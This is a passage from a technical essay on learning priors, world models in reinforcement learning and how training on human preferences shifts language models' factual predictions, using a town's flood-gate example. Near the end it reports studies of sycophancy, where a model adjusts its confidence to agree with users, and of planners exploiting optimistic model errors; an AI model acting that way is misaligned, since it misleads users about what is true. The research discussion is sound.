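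Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude the grue computer as unnatural. They suggest calling a computer natural if some agreed reference computer can imitate it with a short interpreter. They admit that nobody has agreed on the reference computer, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Goodman's problem therefore recurs in the choice of reference computer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that for any particular sequence, we can choose two computers that assign it complexities as far apart as we like.

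### What Solomonoff's guarantee covers

Solomonoff's prior does come with an impressive guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\xi$ the average of all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. At each step, measure how far the predictions of $\xi$ are from the true probabilities using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when they agree and at most 2:

$$h_t = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\right)^2$$

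Here $a$ ranges over the possible next observations and $x_{<t}$ is everything observed so far. The expected total over the whole infinite future then has a fixed limit:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t] \le K(\mu) \ln 2$$

If the shortest program for the true environment is 100 bits long, the total error can't exceed about 69. Since that limit covers infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. On a computer where the same environment takes 110 bits, the limit rises by about 7, so the choice of computer matters little in the long run.

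But the guarantee doesn't specify when the errors happen. All 69 units could fall in the first few hundred predictions, which may be the predictions a town needs. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the prior can have a large effect in the short term.

It also covers only environments that a computer program could generate, including ones that involve chance. The universe may be one of these, but Sterkenburg thinks this is hard to judge. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature isn't, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

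A more practical problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Hilary Putnam found the reason in an argument against an earlier project of this kind. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can compute its forecast for each successive binary digit and output a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Any predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

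Engineers can still build approximations. But Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), points out that two defences of the method then conflict. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of computer by saying that all versions agree in the long run, and they answer the worry about uncomputability by offering approximations, but the approximations lack that long-run agreement. According to Sterkenburg, any method a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal under some choice of universal computer and some set of limits. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore gives an engineer little guidance.

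Real learners consider far fewer hypotheses than Solomonoff's, and often the true one isn't among them. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, call a set of models $Q_\theta$ misspecified if, for some action $a$, even the best of them stays a positive distance from the true process $Q$:

$$\min_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\left(Q(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\right) > 0$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. With enough data, such a learner settles on the wrong model that fits best. Suppose that, with the gate shut, the daily chance of a flood is 2% in the dry season and 10% in the wet season, but the model allows only one figure for the whole year. If the log covers both seasons equally, the learner settles on 6%, which is wrong every day of the year, and more data only increases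 its confidence in that figure. The best-fitting wrong model can also depend on the learner's own behaviour. A planner that shuts the gate only in the dry season will settle on 2%, and will underestimate the risk fivefold if it ever shuts the gate in the wet season.

### Different hidden causes, same data

The green and grue hypotheses make different predictions about something people will eventually see, but other rival models make the same predictions for every observation of the kind already in the log, however long the log gets. A model is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, apart from versions with harmless differences such as the order of the variables.

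Suppose rain and snowmelt vary independently in the hills, and the gauges record an unknown mixture of the two. Write $X = g(Z_1, Z_2)$ for the gauge readings, where $Z_1$ is the rain and $Z_2$ is the snowmelt. Independent component analysis is a method for recovering $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from $X$, but it fails if $g$ can be any smooth, reversible function, including a nonlinear one. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen.

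A simple case shows why. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ follow the usual bell curve, each measured from its average and with a variance of 1, and define two new variables:

$$W_1 = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad W_2 = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are also independent and follow the bell curve with a variance of 1. A model that treats them as the sources, with $g$ adjusted to match, produces exactly the same readings. The same problem arises with other source distributions, because a nonlinear function can transform each source to follow a bell curve and then mix them.

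Unsupervised disentanglement fails for the same reason. The goal is for a network to separate the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and position, without anyone labelling them. But a network can reproduce the images perfectly using factors that each blend size with position.

This is harmless for forecasting the gauges, but it matters when the council asks what would happen if a warm spell doubled the snowmelt and the rain stayed the same. The model with $W_1$ and $W_2$ has no variable for snowmelt, so an engineer who mistook $W_2$ for it would get the wrong answer to this interventional question, even though every ordinary forecast would be correct.

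Observing the river under different conditions can distinguish the rival models. If a stormy year raises the variance of the rain from 1 to 4 but leaves the snowmelt and the mixing function unchanged, the correlation between $W_1$ and $W_2$ rises from 0 to 0.6, so they can't be the independent sources. Rain and snowmelt remain uncorrelated.

Causal representation learning extends this idea to hidden variables that affect one another, as rain affects how wet the soil is. The changes between environments can be hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes (a roof over the hillside), or soft ones, which only alter how it responds to them (new drains). Many earlier proofs of uniqueness needed hard interventions, changes to one variable at a time, advance knowledge of which environments changed the same variable, or a simple mixing function. Ng and colleagues proved, without any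 of these requirements, that soft changes to several unknown variables at once are enough to recover the complete diagram of which hidden variable affects which.

They did have to assume that the mixing is reversible, that the random noise takes one of certain forms, such as a bell curve added to each variable, and that the environments differ in enough independent ways. With three hidden variables that all depend directly on one another, one of their conditions alone requires ten environments. Even then, if rain affects the river both directly and through the soil, the variable the method recovers for soil wetness may have some rain mixed into it. Ng and colleagues checked the theory in simulations, where they knew the true causes. On a real river, someone would have to judge whether the assumptions hold, and that judgment would act much like a prior.

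### When models agree

Separately trained models end up alike, even though data and theory leave so much open. Williams thought the best explanation for agreement among scientists might be that they have found out how things are. Similarly, neural networks might end up alike because they represent the world as it is.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and improve, their internal representations converge, even between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they thought the networks were approaching an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure, and tested this by checking whether different networks place the same items close together. For example, if a picture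 network places a photograph of a heron near one of a stork, the test checks whether a text network places their captions near each other.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes their findings. Similarity scores can rise just because the networks are larger, or because researchers compare many layers and combine the results. When Gröger and colleagues used random reshuffling to work out what scores chance would produce and corrected for it, the trend towards overall similarity largely vanished. Larger networks still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are.

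Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), however, showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, so whether there is overall convergence is still open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis can't be assessed until someone specifies what counts as "the same" representation. If any linear transformation is allowed, agreement on a small sample can be almost automatic. For example, with 100 pictures and 1,000 numbers for each, a suitable transformation will usually turn one network's representation into another's exactly. If all distances have to match, networks of different sizes generally can't agree.

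Even real convergence might come from something the networks share other than the truth. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Trained models scored 0.612 and models with random weights scored 0.864, so architecture alone can produce a lot of similarity. The paper concludes that whatever similarity survives training comes from shared architecture and data, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. I think its explanation of the similarity is plausible, but it goes too far in ruling the similarity out as evidence.

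 Two trained models can differ more than two random ones in most respects and still have learned some of the same facts.

Agreement between models is evidence for a claim only if the models would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. If ten companies trained river models on the log that leaves out the shepherd's phone calls, that gap would lead all ten models to make the same mistake about the gate. Agreement between a picture network and a text network is better evidence because their data differ more, but people chose both what to photograph and what to write about.

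This favours the modest reading in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence is largely unexplored in world models that take actions as input.

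In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its variable can be translated into the other's terms. Suppose a still reservoir has fifty gauges on each bank, all with small independent errors. The water level explains everything the two banks' readings have in common, and it can be worked out almost exactly from either bank's readings. A hidden variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation is guaranteed if and only if the variable meets these conditions. Any model that explains why the banks agree therefore has to contain the water level in some form, whatever its builders care about.

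This is a better reason than entrenchment for thinking that some variables aren't just a human convenience. But not every part of the world has a natural latent, and the argument that learners will tend to find the ones that exist is still informal. The theorem also assumes agents who already agree in their predictions, so it can't settle a dispute between someone who expects a green emerald and someone who expects a blue one.

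### Is a prior a normative bias?

Every learner needs a prior or something that serves the same purpose, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that no such starting point has an absolute justification. That doesn't make every prior a normative bias. Suppose two engineers have to forecast weekend floods on a river with no records. From other rivers they know, one expects floods on 5% of weekends and the other on 20%, and each gives that estimate as much weight as 20 weekends of data. After they watch the river for 100 weekends and see floods on 20 of them, their forecasts are 17.5% and 20%. The data has narrowed the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 2.5, and neither engineer's prior reflected a preference about whether the river should flood.

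Suppose the first engineer chose 5% because the mayor wants visitors at the festival. The arithmetic and the forecasts are the same, but the prior is now distorted by preference. If the mayor started hoping for a flood, this engineer would change the prior, while an engineer who had based it on other rivers would keep it. Nobody can detect this difference from the number alone. A mayor who understood the table of emeralds could get the same result by choosing a convenient definition of "simple".

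Interests can also shape a model through its prior. If a model's language has short names for streets in the rich district and long ones for streets in the poor district across the river, hypotheses about the rich district start with higher probabilities, and the model needs data from fewer floods to learn them. Given enough data, it may forecast floods equally well in both districts, but the poor district will have waited longer for good forecasts.

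A prior is an epistemic norm when people choose it for reasons unrelated to the answer they want, and a normative bias when they choose it for the answer it gives. This also applies to the "neutral" prior assumed in the Scientist AI proposal. The council can guard against the mayor by having its engineers write down their priors, and their reasons, before anyone works out what they imply for the festival. It can also publish the forecasts that follow from several reasonable priors. If they are all near 20%, the choice of prior hardly matters. If they range from 5% to 20%, the data haven't settled the question yet, and the council should plan for the whole range.

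## What training for reward leaves out of the model

A prior determines which model is chosen when the data can't separate them. The training objective also determines which of a model's errors training will correct. If the council trains its river model to predict every gauge, a wrong forecast on either bank raises the training error, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that error. If the council instead trains the model to predict only the future cost of floods in the rich district, the model may treat flooded farms and dry farms as the same condition. When the rich district faces the same cost either way, this mistake doesn't raise the training error, so the model can keep making it however long the log gets.

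Many AI systems learn this second way, from reward. How much of the world a system's model leaves out depends largely on how many different goals the system has to pursue.

### Two rooms that are worth the same

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total future reward an agent expects from it, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, a room $d$ steps from it is worth $\gamma^d$, so two rooms two steps from the goal are each worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, even if they are at opposite ends of the maze. A model that only has to get values right may predict that a door leads to one of these rooms when it leads to the other.

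Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the exact condition under which this happens. It uses the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead. For a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state, it adds the reward expected now to the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

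$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbf{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

Here $p$ is the transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state. A second model, with its own rewards and transition kernel, has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

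A planner that uses only those policies and functions behaves the same with either model. In the maze, $v$ is 0.81 in both rooms, so a model can shift probability from one room to the other without changing the result.

A second goal can change that. Suppose it is one step from the first room and three steps from the second:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the first goal | 0.81 | 0.81 |
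| Value for the second goal | 0.9 | 0.729 |

A model that confuses the rooms now gets the second goal's values wrong, and training can correct it. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that enough of them leave only the true model. If there are finitely many states and actions, it is enough to have one policy per action and as many independent value functions as there are states.

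Engineers sometimes want the smaller set of requirements, because a model with limited capacity can't get everything right. Grimm and colleagues restricted the size of their models in three simple tasks and found that models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models trained to predict transitions. The advantage was largest for the smallest models. They argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

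This is selection by interest, since the reward determines what the model has to get right. But it can do more damage than the council's decision to give the poor quarter a single vague figure. That figure could be true, whereas a value-equivalent model can predict with complete confidence that a door leads to the wrong room. The error isn't distortion by preference, because the reward doesn't favour either room, but training doesn't push the prediction towards the truth either.

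### Accurate forecasts, bad plans

Training a model only to predict has a different drawback, because it gives more weight to situations that are common in the data, while a planner may depend on a few rare ones. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared each model's likelihood, the probability it gave to what happened next, with the reward a planner earned by using it. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data covering the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

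They then took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would make it worse for planning but no worse at prediction. They changed only its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly.

Planners can also find a model's errors on their own. *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states in which an accurate model is mistaken, and Yu and colleagues note that planners tend to favor states where the model is too optimistic. Suppose ten schedules for the relief gate would work equally well, and the model's forecasts are randomly too optimistic for some and too pessimistic for others. A planner that picks the schedule with the best forecast will pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. The council will be disappointed, much as if an engineer had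 adjusted the forecast to please the mayor, but here the optimism comes from choosing among ten forecasts that have no overall bias.

In 2017, Farahmand and colleagues proposed a compromise called value-aware model learning, which penalizes a model's errors according to how much they change its estimates of value. Other remedies followed, and Wei, Lambert and colleagues sorted them into families in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

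Value-aware training can introduce errors of its own. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analysed a family of these methods that includes MuZero's. They showed that when a model gives probabilities rather than a single prediction, the usual way of estimating the loss adds an unwanted term:

$$\text{estimated loss} = \text{error in expected value} + \text{variance of the model's predicted values}$$

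Suppose a street floods on half of all storm days, and a flooded street is worth 0 and a dry one 1. The true model gives an expected value of 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. A false model predicts that the street will be half flooded on every storm day, which is worth 0.5 with a variance of 0. Neither has any error in expected value, but the loss also penalises variance in the model's predictions, so it favours the false model even though the street is never half flooded. Voelcker and colleagues fix this by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. They also proved that a model without any randomness can be good enough for estimating values one step ahead in a random world. This is convenient for a planner, but it means that a model can give correct values without representing how uncertain the world is.

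### Working backwards from values to the world

Reward can still teach an agent a lot about how its environment works. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* describes a test in Crafter, a game where a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers edited scenes to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, excluding scenes where the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the agent gave its highest value to the version with both. It had learned this rule of the game, although it was rewarded only for achievements and changes in health.

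In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent's Q-values determine the whole transition kernel. A Q-value is the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Q-learning, a standard method, takes the environment as fixed and adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. The paper's method, P-learning, takes the Q-values as fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the two agree.

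With a finite number of states, the problem is a set of linear equations. Let $M$ be a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state, where each entry is what arriving in that state is worth for that goal. For a given state and action, let $P$ list the probabilities of the possible next states, and let $Q$ list the agent's Q-values for the different goals. Then $MP = Q$. Starting from an initial guess $P_0$, P-learning converges to

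$$P_\infty = M^+Q + (I - M^+M)P_0$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which undoes $M$ as far as possible. The first term is the part of the answer that the Q-values determine. The second is the part of the initial guess that remains because the Q-values don't constrain it.

Suppose a door leads to the first room 80% of the time and to the second room 20% of the time, and P-learning starts from a guess of 30% and 70%. With only the first goal, $M$ is the single row (0.81, 0.81), and $Q$ is 0.81 whatever the door's probabilities are. The first term is (0.5, 0.5) and the second is (−0.2, 0.2), so their sum is the initial guess, (0.3, 0.7). Adding the second goal gives the agent another Q-value, $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.729 = 0.8658$. The two equations have only one solution, so the second term is zero and P-learning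 recovers the true 80% and 20%.

The number of goals needed for a unique answer depends on how random the environment is. If an action can lead to any state, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, chosen so that no column of $M$ is a combination of the others. If every action has one certain result, the columns only need to differ from one another, and a single goal achieves this for almost every reward function. A maze with one rewarded cell is an exception because cells equally far from the reward tie, but adding a little noise to the reward breaks the ties. In between, if an action can lead to only $N$ known states, $N - 1$ suitable goals are enough. Extra policies or discount factors can't generally replace extra goals. Letcher and colleagues found environments with as few as four states in which no single goal identifies the kernel, even given the Q-values for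 every policy and every discount factor.

They tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells:

| Version of FourRooms | What an action does | Training goals that were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction | 1, with noise added to the reward |
| Windy | Moves it in the chosen direction half the time, and otherwise to one side or the other | 4, if the method knows that moves are local |
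| Teleporting | In four special cells, sends it to a random cell in the diagonally opposite room | 20 |

The first two numbers match the theory. In the windy version, the agent can end up in any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, so $N$ is 5. In the teleporting version, the general guarantee requires 68 goals, but 20 were enough for plans made in the extracted model to come within about 0.1% of the best possible return on two new goals.

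Results in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, went further beyond the theory. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions. The agents' Q-values were fairly inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Plans made with that model were close to optimal for goals unlike any in training, such as reaching a particular joint speed. Across 42 network sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98, so better agents almost always had more accurate models. But this was one simple task, and the researchers varied only network size, which could improve return and model accuracy separately.

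Another experiment used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. One agent learned from goals about position and another from goals about speed. Their extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so different goals had produced nearly the same model, including the same mistakes. Those mistakes probably came from something the agents shared, such as their training method or the way the researchers extracted the models, rather than from their goals.

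P-learning needs access to an agent's Q-values. Letcher and colleagues haven't extended it to environments that the agent only partly observes, or tested it on very large environments.

### What a capable agent has to know

For agents that can pursue goals with several steps, an observer doesn't even need the values. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer the agent a choice between two goals and watch what it does.

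Suppose the agent will open the relief gate 100 times. Its first action commits it to one of two goals: the water falls at most $k$ times, or it falls more than $k$ times. A competent agent usually picks the more likely one. If it picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90, the observer can try the numbers in between to find where its choice switches. A switch near 80 means that opening the gate lowers the water about 80% of the time.

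For an agent that can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and whose chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of a true probability of 80% can be off by at most 6 percentage points. For a true probability of 1%, the limit is about 1.5 points, which allows an estimate of zero. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence and still treat a one-in-a-hundred flood as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not need to learn rare transitions. This omission is serious if the rare transitions are the dangerous ones.

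The theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. It also assumes the agent doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and environments that are only partly visible. For agents that randomize, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half and gives a looser limit on the error.

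Richens and colleagues also proved that their result depends on the goals taking several steps. An agent can be perfect at getting immediate results even when we can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its behaviour. Even perfect performance on longer goals doesn't require every kind of causal knowledge. If two things always change in the same step, an agent may not need to know which causes the other until someone changes how the environment works.

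An agent may not use the model that an observer can recover from its behaviour. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so an agent can satisfy it without representing anything the chosen variables leave out.

### Did evolution train perception for reward?

Psychologists and philosophers have a similar argument about living things, since natural selection rewards survival and reproduction rather than accuracy. Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues proved a "fitness beats truth" theorem, which compares two strategies for an animal that receives an ambiguous signal. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and acts as if it were certain, while the "fitness-only" strategy works out the expected payoff of each option directly. Over all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better is at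 least $(n-3)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. With 100 perceptions, that is about 98%. Hoffman concludes that evolution has almost certainly not given us accurate perceptions of reality.

The theorem's "truth" strategy is a weak competitor, though. Suppose an animal comes to a river that is shallow with probability 60% and deep with probability 40%. If it crosses, it gains 1 unit of fitness if the water is shallow and loses 10 if the water is deep. The truth animal decides that the river is shallow and crosses, for an expected loss of 3.4. The fitness-only animal stays on the bank, but so would an animal that accurately perceived both probabilities and then weighed the payoffs. The theorem counts against throwing away uncertainty, which a calibrated world model doesn't do. The theorem also gives payoff functions with no pattern the same weight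 as any others, much as the no-free-lunch theorems weight all possible worlds equally.

Marlene Berke and colleagues challenged the conclusion with evolutionary simulations. When their simulated creatures had a single fixed goal, perception could evolve to track payoff instead of the facts. When the goals kept changing and perception couldn't change to match, evolution favoured accurate perception. A creature that only needs water can see places as good or bad for drinking, but if it will need shelter tomorrow, it has to remember what those places are like.

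Like the two rooms, the simulations support the conclusion that a learner with a single goal can merge things that differ, but has to keep them apart when its goals vary. I find that more persuasive than the theorem, because animals and useful AI systems both have to do more than one thing. The simulations can't, however, establish how accurate human perception is.

### Keeping the model and the planner apart

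Engineers could avoid relying on a variety of goals by training the world model only to predict and giving the reward only to the planner. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* that this makes failures easier to trace and lets engineers design, test and replace each part separately.

*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), an essay on whether goals and intelligence can be cleanly separated, explains why separating them takes extra storage and computation. A model that has to serve any future goal must store information that the current goal doesn't need, and searching through its predictions before every action takes a great deal of computation. Training a policy that goes straight from situation to action is often more efficient, but the resulting system is less flexible. If reward alone trained the system, whatever was irrelevant to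 that reward is missing, and no later planner can recover it.

Robotics researchers increasingly combine prediction and action selection in one system. Lu and colleagues review "world-action models", which predict what the robot will see and generate its actions. Some use a single network for both, and others have separate parts that exchange information. Separate parts are easier to control and adapt, but connecting them makes the design more complicated. They may also share a training objective, so separating them doesn't guarantee that reward has no influence on prediction.

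Whether reward biases a model depends largely on how training uses it. MuZero learns to predict rewards, and training compares its predictions with the rewards the agent actually received, so an overoptimistic prediction counts as an error. The risk is greater when training adjusts the model to maximize predicted reward, because training can then raise the prediction by making the model more optimistic instead of finding a better plan. That optimism is a distortion by preference, and a similar risk arises when people reward a language model for answers they like. *Mismatched No More* trains the model and policy together but includes a safeguard. A classifier learns to distinguish the model's predicted transitions from real ones, the model learns to make its transitions look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where they don't.

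Even a model that never receives a reward can be affected by the planner's goals, because the planner determines which data are collected. Lambert and colleagues note that agents mostly collect data on the way to their goals and leave much of the environment unexplored. When they trained models only on data gathered during the cart task, the models predicted the rest of the state space poorly. If the council's planner never opens the gate in dry weather, the river model will have to extrapolate from other conditions to predict what opening it would do. Engineers who want a model that can serve other goals therefore have to gather data that the current planner does not need.

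Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, brings preferences and predictions closer together. It has no separate reward. Instead, it represents preferences as a probability distribution over observations, in which the outcomes the agent wants are the probable ones. An agent scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, and chooses a plan with a low score:

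$$G(\pi) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, \tilde{p}(o)\right) + \text{ambiguity}$$

Here $q(o \mid \pi)$ is what the agent predicts it will observe if it follows the plan, $\tilde{p}(o)$ is what it prefers to observe, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The ambiguity term penalizes plans that lead to observations from which the agent would learn little about the true state of the world.

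Suppose the council wants floods to be rare, and its preferred distribution gives a flood a probability of 1%. The council's model predicts a 20% chance of a flood if the gate stays shut and 5% if it opens. Leaving ambiguity aside, the scores are about 0.43 for shut and 0.04 for open, so the council opens the gate. The calculation works only if the forecasts, which come from the evidence, stay separate from the 1%, which comes from what the council wants. But all three numbers are probabilities of a flood, and some accounts of active inference describe the preferred distribution as what the agent "expects" to observe. An engineer who took that literally and published 1% as the forecast would be making the same adjustment as the engineer who wanted to please the mayor.

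## How training on human preferences shifts factual predictions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This training doesn't favour a pleasant continuation over an equally common unpleasant one. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, so companies train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences. The result, called an aligned model, is much more useful. But because the further training rewards answers that people approve of, it can change what the model predicts as well as how politely it answers.

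### From comparisons to a new model

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. They assume that the chance of answer $i$ beating answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

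This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice people made, so training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible.

Engineers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result:

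$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself.

Suppose someone asks a base model whether the town's festival will flood, and it answers "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80%, which is what the evidence supports. The raters know how past festivals turned out and always choose the correct answer, so "no" wins 80% of comparisons. That makes $e^r$ four times as large for "no" as for "yes". With $\beta = 1$, training raises the odds of "no" from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. The model now answers "yes" only about 6% of the time, although every rater was honest. If the raters also liked good news and chose "no" 90% of the time, the figure would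 fall below 3%.

Models become less calibrated when they are trained on human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews several studies in which base models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities and further training made them significantly worse. One proposed cause is that reward models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Another is "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the favourite answer, leaving little for others that may be correct. Calibration worsens most in the probabilities the model assigns to words. The confidence an aligned model states when asked tends to be better calibrated.

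*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. It also cites benchmark scoring as a cause, though this is unrelated to anyone's preferences about the answer. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

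### A truthful judge and a flood that never happens

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss can lead a model to learn false probabilities even when the judge always tells the truth.

Suppose a street gets a metre of water on half of storm days and stays dry on the other half, but never gets half a metre. A council trains a model on a judge's comparisons instead of the flood records. The judge sees two possible outcomes at a time and says which is closer to what happened.

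| Outcomes compared | Winner if the street stayed dry | Winner if it got a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Dry or half a metre | Dry | Half a metre |
| Half a metre or a metre | Half a metre | A metre |
| Dry or a metre | Dry | A metre |

Each outcome wins half of its comparisons. If the council applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own probabilities, the loss for a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ is

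$$\ell_{\text{BT}} = -\log \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + p(l)}$$

When two outcomes each win half of their comparisons, this loss is lowest if the model gives them the same probability. The model therefore gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, including the half-metre flood that never happens. Half a metre wins comparisons because it is closer to either extreme than the opposite extreme is, regardless of how often it occurs.

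The comparisons do contain enough information to get the right answer. A loss that includes the judge's rule adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes $y$ that would have led the judge to give the verdict $u$:

$$\ell_{\text{judge}} = -\log \sum_{y \,:\, \text{verdict}(y) = u} p(y)$$

If half-metre floods sometimes happened, the judge would sometimes call a tie between "dry" and "a metre". The judge never calls a tie, so this loss is lowest when the model gives half a metre a probability of zero and the other two outcomes 50% each.

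Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it mustn't touch. A language model reads a description of the layout and the push, then gives probabilities for 12 outcomes, which combine where the cube ends up, whether anything touches the protected object and whether the cube drops. The nine outcomes that involve contact or a drop count as hazards. The outcome also depends on friction, delay and a small position error, which the model doesn't see. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these hidden factors for each push, so they knew the true probabilities exactly.

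Shi and colleagues first trained the model on the true probabilities. On new layouts, its estimate of the total hazard probability was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued its training with verdicts from a truthful judge. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that didn't occur in any of the 80 runs for that push. More comparisons didn't help, because the model was approaching the loss's optimum, which they had calculated before training would put 37.9 points on such outcomes. Training on the same comparisons with the judge-aware loss left at most 1.4 points on them.

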